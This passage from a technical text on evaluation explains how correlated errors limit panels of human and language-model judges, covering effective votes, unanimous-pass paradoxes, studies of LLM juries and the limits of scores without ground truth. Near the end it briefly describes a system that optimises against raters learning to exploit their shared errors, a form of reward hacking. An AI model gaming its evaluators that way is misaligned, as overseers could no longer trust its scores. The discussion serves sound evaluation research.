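Applying the logic correctly takes care, and Corrada-Emmanuel's own demonstration contains an error. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing answer A, answer B or a tie for each. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on each of the three labels, but one does, so the alarm should not have gone off. If A is right in 4 comparisons, B in 16 and a tie in 5, the verdicts can be matched to the key so that one grader gets 3, 10 and 5 of these right and the other gets 4, 16 and 3.

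A correct alarm never gives a false positive, but it misses many unreliable reviewers, and it misses more when reviewers share errors. If the shop replaces its two independent reviewers with the pair who trained together, disagreements fall from 208 to 148. Two reviewers who made 100 mistakes each could disagree that often, so the alarm stops, although each reviewer still catches only 80% of the faults.

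## Shared errors and the effective number of votes

Two reviewers who trained together disagree less often than two independent reviewers but can be just as inaccurate, so their agreement deserves less weight. A short formula estimates how much less by converting the correlation between reviewers' errors into an effective number of votes, the number of independent reviewers who would be worth as much as the panel. The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the formula in 1965 for samples in which people from the same group tend to answer alike.

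### From correlation to votes

Suppose $k$ reviewers judge an output and the tester averages their errors, counting 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Each error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation $r$, so their covariance is $r\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, because each pair counts twice. Dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$:

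$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)r\big)$$

If the reviewers are independent, $r$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/k$. The effective number of votes $n$ is the size of the independent panel whose variance, $\sigma^2/n$, matches that of the correlated one:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

As the panel grows, $n$ rises towards $1/r$ and never passes it.

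The shop's two reviewers who trained together each err on 12% of replies. They both err on 4.6% of replies, compared with 1.4% if their errors were independent, so their errors have a correlation of 0.30. The middle row below shows what a larger panel of such reviewers would be worth.

| Error correlation | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 30 reviewers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
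| 0.10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.30, hiring 27 more reviewers adds only 1.2 votes to a panel of three.

A large panel can also look more reliable than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates lasting biases from random errors. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging still cuts their random error to 29% of one evaluator's, so the panel's scores are much steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased.

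### Where the formula misleads

The effective number of votes measures independence, not accuracy. Nine reviewers who decide by tossing separate coins have nine effective votes, but their votes carry no information. The formula also misses constant bias. If every reviewer scores every reply one point too high, that error doesn't vary from reply to reply, so it doesn't affect $r$.

Unequal correlations are another difficulty. If nine of ten equally accurate reviewers always give identical verdicts and the tenth is independent, the average correlation is 0.8, which gives 1.2 effective votes. That figure is correct for a plain average of the ten verdicts, but under majority rule the panel has only one effective vote, because the nine always win. A tester who knew that the nine always agreed could give the independent reviewer half the total weight and get two effective votes.

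The average correlation also does not show whether some outputs fool most of the panel. Suppose two pools of reviewers are each wrong 25% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.12. In the pool without traps, 10% of reviewers misjudge each output in one half of the set, and 40% misjudge each output in the other half. In the pool with traps, 20% of reviewers misjudge each of nine outputs in ten, and 70% misjudge the remaining one. The formula gives both pools the same effective number of votes at every panel size.

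| Panel size | Majority wrong, no traps | Majority wrong, traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 17% |
| 11 | 12% | 10% |
| 101 | 1% | 10% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in the general case, the majority's error rate tends to the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right as the panel grows. Correlation that never pushes members' accuracy below chance only slows the decline in the majority's error rate.

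Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, though with so few such problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. Chen also shows that panels of three or more can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often every member fails, so no calculation from pairs could have determined the rate.

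How often all the models failed the same question depended heavily on its format. Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed the same ten questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, this almost never happened, since with so many models at least one is likely to guess right. However, five language models graded the written answers, and they may have jointly rejected correct answers to a few of the ten questions.

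### When a unanimous pass is a warning

If everyone can fail at once, adding agreeing witnesses can make a verdict less believable. Suppose that 5% of the time, a flaw in the shop's instructions makes every reviewer pass everything. Otherwise the reviewers are independent, with the usual detection rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10%, and 20% of replies are faulty. For a reply that all $k$ reviewers pass, Bayes' rule gives

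$$P(\text{faulty}) = \frac{0.2\,(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k)}{0.2\,(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k) + 0.8\,(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.9^k)}$$

| Reviewers, all passing | Chance of a fault if instructions are always sound | Chance of a fault with the 5% flaw | Chance that the flaw was at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 8% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 12% | 61% |

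As more reviewers all pass a reply, the chance that it has a fault returns toward 20%, the same as if nobody had read it. Reviewers who are working properly each wrongly flag one good reply in ten, so thirty of them would all pass a good reply only 4% of the time. Thirty passes are therefore more likely to come from reviewers using the flawed instructions, whose passes give no information about whether the reply has a fault.

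The reversal depends on those false alarms, because a unanimous pass is suspicious only when a sound panel would usually have cast at least one dissenting vote. If the reviewers never flagged a good reply, a unanimous pass would be normal, and the chance of a fault would level off at about 1.2% instead of climbing.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues worked out the effect for police identity parades in *Too good to be true* (2016). They used an experiment in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and assumed that witnesses would pick an innocent one 13% of the time. They also supposed that one parade in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. Given even prior odds of guilt, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses, below 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is this bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker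 evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that a defendant whom the judges unanimously condemn goes free. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges, and in the identity-parade model, guilt is barely more likely than not when 23 witnesses all identify the same suspect. The Talmud's own reason for the rule is that sentencing must wait a day in case new points for the defence emerge. Gunn and colleagues concede that judges talk to one another, so the model's exact figures don't apply to their verdicts.

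### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent language models are of one another as judges. The panel was nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken all nine.

The main test used 1,000 examples from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per example. Kohli drew equally from examples with low, medium and high human disagreement. Each model labeled one text as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither, and Kohli counted the label as wrong if it differed from the majority human label.

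The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the models were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6, and five models already provide 1.96.

To estimate how accurate the panel would have been if its models had erred independently, Kohli measured how often each model confused one label with another at each level of human disagreement. Kohli then simulated judges that had the same confusion rates but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. All nine real models were wrong on 51 examples, whereas fewer than one such example would be expected under independence. The models gave a unanimous label on 319 examples and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

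Kohli repeated the test on two other parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

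The comparison with the best single model slightly understates the panel's benefit, because nobody can identify the best model without an answer key. On MNLI the average member was right 67.5% of the time, so a team picking one model at random would have gained 4.5 points on average by using all nine.

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the models' answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors.

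More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. On MNLI, the Dawid–Skene algorithm did worse than a plain majority, at 70.7%. Weights based on each model's measured accuracy reached only 72.2%, even though setting them required the answer key. The best consistent result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if errors were independent. Weights that accounted for the correlations raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

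The formula describes a plain average. A weighting scheme that uses the pattern of dependence can do better, as Balasubramanian and colleagues showed on other tasks, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can get a third effective vote from such a panel.

### Contested answers and interchangeable people

The human majority is a doubtful answer key when people are split. If 52 people choose one label and 48 choose another, nine models that agree with the 48 are counted as sharing an error, even though their answer is defensible. This happened to some extent, as 36 of the 51 examples that every model got wrong came from the third of examples with the most human disagreement.

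But contested labels don't explain most of the result. On the 179 examples where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure of the four datasets.

Kohli's comparison with people is much weaker. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people has 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but did not test an actual group of ten as a panel. Instead, Kohli drew ten labels at random for each example, treating the annotators as interchangeable. This fairly represents strangers drawn from a crowd, but colleagues who trained together might share many more errors. Random mistakes also make people look independent without making them better at the task.

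Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three parts of ChaosNLI. By Kohli's method, they were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than the nine. But the effective number depends on what the panel is for. If a tester wants to know how divisive an output is, the models' votes need to reproduce the split among people, and the 32 models did this about as well as two to four randomly chosen people.

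A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges check facts about products, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges, seven models with three prompts each, amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority vote outperformed every individual judge. An expert reviewed 100 of the unanimous labels and found none that needed changing.

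The task was more clear-cut than Kohli's, which probably helped. Some of the panel's 95% accuracy is circular, because the researchers accepted a label as correct without review if the majority agreed with the program that generated it. The audit of unanimous labels is better evidence, although finding no errors in a sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

### Why more accurate models share more errors

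Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that better models tend to have more correlated errors. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

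Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and that more accurate models did too, even after controlling for company. On the 71-model leaderboard, when two models were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer on about 13 percentage points more of the questions that both got wrong, compared with an increase of only two points for sharing a company.

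The regression doesn't show why. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models are converging, citing other research that found similar internal representations in different models. Part of the pattern may come from which questions strong models still get wrong. A weak model also makes haphazard errors on easy questions, while a strong one fails mainly on questions with a plausible wrong option, which other strong models tend to choose too. Mistakes in the answer key would add to this, because two good models that correctly answer a mislabelled question are both marked wrong for the same answer.

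Shared errors distort automated grading, whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, this method overrated models less accurate than the reference model, because it counted their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 75% for the average model. The four best models each did better alone than the majority, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. If models of this quality had made errors independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so weak models outvoting strong ones can't fully explain the result. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option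 87% of the time on average.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively knows the answer.

### Designing for independence

A tester can't calculate the correlation between reviewers' errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Without an answer key, the tester has to plan for independence beforehand by making sure the reviewers share as few sources of error as possible.

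The easiest measure is to hide reviewers' verdicts from one another until everyone has recorded one. Research on eyewitnesses supports this. According to *European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions, false identifications are more likely when the officer running a line-up knows who the suspect is or gives suggestive instructions. The study also cites an argument for relying on a witness's initial response, before later events contaminate it. Scarinci and colleagues followed the same principle by hiding the first expert's labels and the panel's votes from a second expert who rechecked their audit.

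Separately written instructions protect against the flaw that made thirty passes worthless. Suppose two managers each write reviewing guidelines from the shop's policy without consulting each other, and five reviewers use each version. If each version independently has a 5% chance of containing the flaw, the chance that a reply is faulty when all ten reviewers pass it falls from 3.2% to 0.2%. That benefit would disappear if both managers misunderstood the policy in the same way.

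For language models, the evidence on varying the wording is discouraging but incomplete. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) identifies the wording of the scoring instruction as a source of error for a team that uses only one version, and proposes measuring that error with paraphrases, preferably more than three. Kohli's rewordings made almost no difference, but all nine models received the same new wording at once, so the experiment didn't test a mixture of wordings. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time. This changed the judge's labels, but its errors usually stayed more correlated with the rest of the panel's than they would have if the labels had changed at random. None of these experiments deliberately included a misleading instruction, the case where separate wordings should help most.

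Giving reviewers different sources of information helps when the whole panel lacks a fact. Several of the hardest Colombian-law questions concerned a document that the models had not received, and adding a sixteenth model would not have supplied it. If a parcel is late, the shop could give one reviewer the carrier's log and have another phone the warehouse. The results from *Nexus* support this, since running code raised accuracy even on a test set where a panel alone had not helped.

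Different training is harder to arrange than it looks. Knight and Leveson's programmers came from two universities, but their programs still shared faults. Kohli's most strongly correlated pair of models was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families reduces error correlation but hardly changes how often both accept the same false claim.

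Some diversity helps when the panel members are of similar quality. With three judges, Scarinci and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy from three model families using one prompt each and 89.9% from one family using three prompts. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model, and the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. But among all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of varying quality, a majority vote typically did worse than the trio's best member.

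A tester who knows the correct answers to some examples can choose panel members by the errors they make rather than by who developed them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the panel's effective size, measured by the variety of its errors, rose by 25% to 56%. They chose and scored the panels on the same examples, so the gains would probably be smaller on new examples.

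Using different methods seems the most promising way to reduce shared errors, because a script that looks up a parcel isn't affected by a reply's soothing tone. But a new kind of judge doesn't necessarily use a different method. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were still correlated. Possible causes include overly literal reading, conventions the rubric left unstated and similar training, but the data could not distinguish between them.

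What the shared errors have in common can suggest which method to add. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built from riddles of many cultures, model judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid alternative answers, but about 5% of answers that were simply correct. Another judge with the same tendency would reject many of the same alternatives. A reviewer who checked each answer against the riddle's clues, without seeing the usual solution, might accept them.

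## What automated raters can add without ground truth

An automated rater can read every reply the shop's assistant sends, which would be impractical for a team of people. Whether its verdicts add evidence depends on what it compares each reply with and how often it makes the same mistakes as the assistant.

### What stands behind a verdict

Suppose the shop asks a language model whether a reply about returning a pair of boots is acceptable. The request could include the returns policy, a note from the head of support on what to look for, or only the reply. The model might give the same verdict in all three cases, but it would be based on the policy in the first, the head of support's opinion in the second, and only the model's training in the third.

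Mughal and Bilal therefore separate how an oracle reaches a verdict from what gives the verdict its authority. They sorted the 83 studies in their review by the main source of authority:

| Source of authority | Studies |
|---|---|
| A written description of intended behaviour | 35 |
| The existing code or its tests | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplied | 7 |
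| A second implementation | 5 |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 |

Forty-two of the studies used no specification. In 22 studies, a language model acted as a judge at some point. The model relied on its own knowledge in nine of them, on a specification in eight and on a person's criteria in three. So a tester who knows only that an "LLM judge" gave a verdict doesn't know what the judge based it on. Mughal and Bilal rank the sources by argument, not by measured error rates, and they concede that a well-tested second program can be more trustworthy than a defective specification.

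*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much access to a source text helps raters check statements that were supposed to follow from it. The study used three raters whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. Without the source, their balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of good outputs left unflagged) was 57% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. With the source it was 78% to 80%, so the worst rater with the source did far better than the best rater without it.

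In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its documents didn't give a figure. A rater that saw only this reply passed it all three times. When it also saw the documents, the same rater found a price per square foot in the first one and flagged the reply.

Giving a rater a correct answer doesn't always work as well as giving it the source. On news summaries, a rater with a good reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 55%, no better than when it had neither the reference nor the source, probably because an acceptable summary can differ from the reference in every sentence. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues drew from their theory failed, but supplying the source has a large effect, and that effect doesn't depend on the theory.

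### Agreement with people

The case for automated raters rests mostly on how often they agree with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

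Those figures leave out ties and comparisons where GPT-4 changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, which together made up more than a third of the votes. With everything included, the figures are 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the chatbots, from 70% for similar ones to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

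Researchers still defend automated raters as they did with GPT-4, by comparing how often the rater agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 rater agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while experts agreed with one another on 58%. The test covered only ten pairs of reports, and the rater's true rate of agreement with experts could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

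Even in a large test, agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rater can agree with people by sharing their biases. Suppose people compare pairs of replies, and in 80% of the pairs each person picks the better reply with probability 85%. In the other 20%, the worse reply is more fluent, and each person picks it with probability 85%.

| Compared with one person | How often right | Agreement with that person |
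|---|---|---|
| Another person | 71% | 74.5% |
| A rater that always picks what most people prefer | 80% | 85% |
| A rater that is always right | 100% | 71% |

The flawless rater agrees with people less than a second person does, so a team choosing by agreement would reject it. The rater that follows popular taste is more accurate than any one person in this example, because it doesn't make their random errors. But the team can't tell from its high agreement whether popular taste is right.

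A comparison with business experts shows that a rater can be consistent and still give wrong scores. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 problems based on cases they had worked on, then spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers. DeepSeek v4-Pro graded the same answers, and its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48 with an individual expert's, compared with 0.35 between two experts. The table shows the average scores out of 5.

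| | Experts | Automated rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The rater put the models in the same order as the experts did, but overrated the best three and underrated the others. Its average score for Mistral Large was below 3, the passing score, while the experts' average was just above 3. Arnal and colleagues think that the rater's higher correlation is an artefact of its more widely spread scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because tau depends only on the order of the scores, and stretching them doesn't change it. A more likely reason is that the rater ranks the strong models first more consistently than the experts do, so its rankings match each expert's more often than two experts' rankings, each with their own quirks,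 match each other.

### Juries and the people they are compared with

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed rating answers with a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large model. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large rater, showed less bias towards its own members' answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

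Some of the most encouraging results since then come from medicine. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 verdicts on ten models' diagnoses, far too many for its expert panels, so a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored them all. The jury generally agreed well with the experts but was consistently stricter, so the researchers used 300 expert scores to adjust the jury's. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites work by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of three models agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another. It also cites a mental-health study in which automated raters hardly agreed with people, perhaps because the criteria were too broad.

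Adding raters to a panel doesn't correct an error that all of them make in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four automated raters were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers. Used on its own, GPT-5.5 passed 17 answers that this clinician considered inappropriate. Accepting answers that at least two of the four raters passed reduced that number only to 16. Requiring all four to pass an answer roughly halved it. Using Grok, one of the four, on its own also roughly halved it, but nobody could have known to pick Grok without the clinician's verdicts.

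An automated rater's agreement with people also depends on which people are used for comparison. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one rater's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the automated rater's scores did.

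A jury of models can hide disagreement among people about the standard. Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Everyone's marks were close together on ten answers. On the contested answers, the examiners split, and none of the 26 models reproduced the minority reading. A tester who saw only the models' marks would have thought the marking rules were clear. Raters also often agree with one another more than with the reference labels, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports for all seven of its panels that used graded scales.

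### Blind spots shared with the system under test

An automated rater adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it judges. This may happen because raters favour their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to reach a conclusion. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later research found that raters recognize and favour their own text, and linked this preference to both the text's familiarity and the model family that wrote it. Choosing a rater from another company may therefore help less than hoped, since a rival's phrasing can be just as familiar.

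The output can also mislead the rater. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, though it could solve at least one of the problems when Zheng and colleagues asked it separately. When they told it to work out its own solution before grading, it still accepted six, and in many cases its working repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. When they had it solve each problem in a separate request, without seeing the wrong answer, and then gave it that solution to grade with, it accepted three. Newer models are much better at maths, but the precaution is easy to take and works for people too.

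Tests written by a language model can require a program's faulty behaviour, so that they fail when somebody fixes the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* planted faults in 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, using only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault.

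Even the lower figures overstate how well such tools perform in normal use, because the researchers kept failing tests to count them. The tools normally rewrite a failing test until it passes on the current code, and discard it if it never does, so they lose tests that expose faults. Of the tests that required faulty behaviour, 83% to 91% still required it several changes later.

A model doesn't have to copy the code it reads, though. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, on 36 real faults in Java programs. For each fault, the models were given a test input that triggered it and asked to write the missing assertion, without being told that anything was wrong. When they could see the whole surrounding class, 54% of their attempts produced an assertion that failed on the faulty version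 and passed on the corrected one, compared with about 40% when they saw less.

This task was easier because the input already reached the fault. But these models also didn't have to rewrite an assertion until it passed, as the models in the Python study did. That requirement may have caused much of the damage in the Python study, and a team can drop it if it is willing to have a person look at the failures.

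The problem is especially clear in search evaluation, where researchers disagree about whether language models should write relevance labels. A model could label far more documents than human assessors have time for. But search engines can also use language models to rank documents, and an engine that ranks by the same model's labels gets a perfect score even when those labels are wrong. A better engine loses points wherever it disagrees with them. As with the human labels that Parry and colleagues studied, a score well above what careful people achieve would be a reason to suspect that the engine shares the labeler's opinions.

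### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Researchers found all these errors by comparing the raters with something outside the panel, such as an expert's grades or a corrected program. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the raters' scores alone would not have been enough to find them.

Write rater $j$'s score for an output as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

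where $q$ is the output's true quality, $b_j$ is how lenient the rater is in general on that request, and $e_j$ is an error that changes from one output to the next and averages zero. Now take any quantity $h$ that also varies between outputs and averages zero. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every rater's error:

$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j$$

Every score is the same as before, and the difference between any two raters' errors is also unchanged because $h$ cancels. Any statistic of the scores, such as an average, a correlation or a measure of disagreement, therefore has the same value whether the true quality is $q$ or $q + h$.

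Suppose three equally lenient raters score two replies. The table gives two explanations of their scores.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 8, 7, 9 | 6, 7, 5 |
| True quality, explanation A | 8 | 6 |
| Errors, explanation A | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 |
| True quality, explanation B | 6 | 8 |
| Errors, explanation B | +2, +1, +3 | −2, −1, −3 |

Two explanations fit the scores exactly. Either reply 1 is better, or reply 2 is better and all three raters overrate reply 1, perhaps because of its soothing tone. Adding a hundred raters who like soothing replies wouldn't help to choose between the explanations.

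Methods such as Dawid and Skene's estimate accuracy from verdicts alone, but they assume that raters' errors are independent, which rules out explanations like B in advance. The proof allows such assumptions but shows that the scores can't confirm them.

Disagreement can even point the wrong way. If $J$ equally lenient raters have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average error correlation of $\rho$, their expected disagreement (the average squared distance of their scores from the panel's mean) is

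$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The rest of $\sigma^2$ remains as error in the panel's mean. With four raters and a correlation of 0.3, 52.5% of the variance shows up as disagreement and 47.5% remains in the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, only 7.5% shows up and 92.5% remains. A team that treated disagreement as a warning would therefore worry more about the first panel, even though its mean has less error.

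### Choosing the highest-scoring output

Shared errors are most dangerous when someone searches for high scores. Suppose the assistant drafts $K$ replies to each customer and sends the one with the highest average score from the panel. That reply may be the best draft or the one the panel overrates most. As $K$ grows, the panel is more likely to badly overrate at least one draft.

Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the harm. Let $v$ be the variance of the panel's average error, and assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. Apart from any general leniency, the panel overstates the quality of the chosen draft by an average of at most

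$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

To see why, let $z_k$ be the panel's error on draft $k$, and let $\lambda$ be any positive number. The largest $e^{\lambda z_k}$ can't exceed the sum of all $K$, and under the assumption each has an average of at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the average of the largest error is at most $\frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$. This bound is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, which gives the limit above.

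The customer cares more about how far the chosen draft falls short of the best one available. The chosen draft scored at least as high as the best one, so a more favourable error must have offset any shortfall in quality. The shortfall can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the drafts, which averages at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. General leniency doesn't affect this gap, because it raises every draft's score equally.

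The table shows the limit on overstatement when each rater's error has a standard deviation of one point.

| Drafts | One rater | Four raters, error correlation 0.3 | Unlimited raters, error correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A panel reduces the risk, but even one with unlimited raters could overstate the quality of the winner of 1,000 drafts by two points. Actual harm may be much lower than these limits. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

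They also tried a panel of five raters on school maths problems. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 3% of its answers were correct. On 120 test problems, the answer with the panel's highest average score was correct 10% of the time, about three percentage points more often than when a single rater chose. The raters clearly added information, since a random pick would have been right 3% of the time. But about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and the panel picked a wrong answer for most of those. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than a plain average.

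The limit applies to a system that keeps drafting in the same way. If the system learns from the raters' scores, it may learn to produce the errors they share, and the assumption about $v$ can fail. Even without training, feedback from a badly informed rater can make the work worse. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work using advice from a rater that couldn't see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told it to revise without advice, the share was 87%.

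### Using two anchors

To measure a shared error, a tester needs an estimate of quality from outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. An anchor has its own error $\eta$, so it gives $q + \eta$ rather than the true quality $q$. Subtracting it from rater $j$'s score gives $e_j - \eta$ instead of the rater's actual error $e_j$. The same $\eta$ appears in the result for every rater, so the anchor's error can't be distinguished from an error that all the raters share.

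Their correction uses two anchors, with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The tester measures one rater's error against the first anchor and another rater's against the second. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the raters' errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

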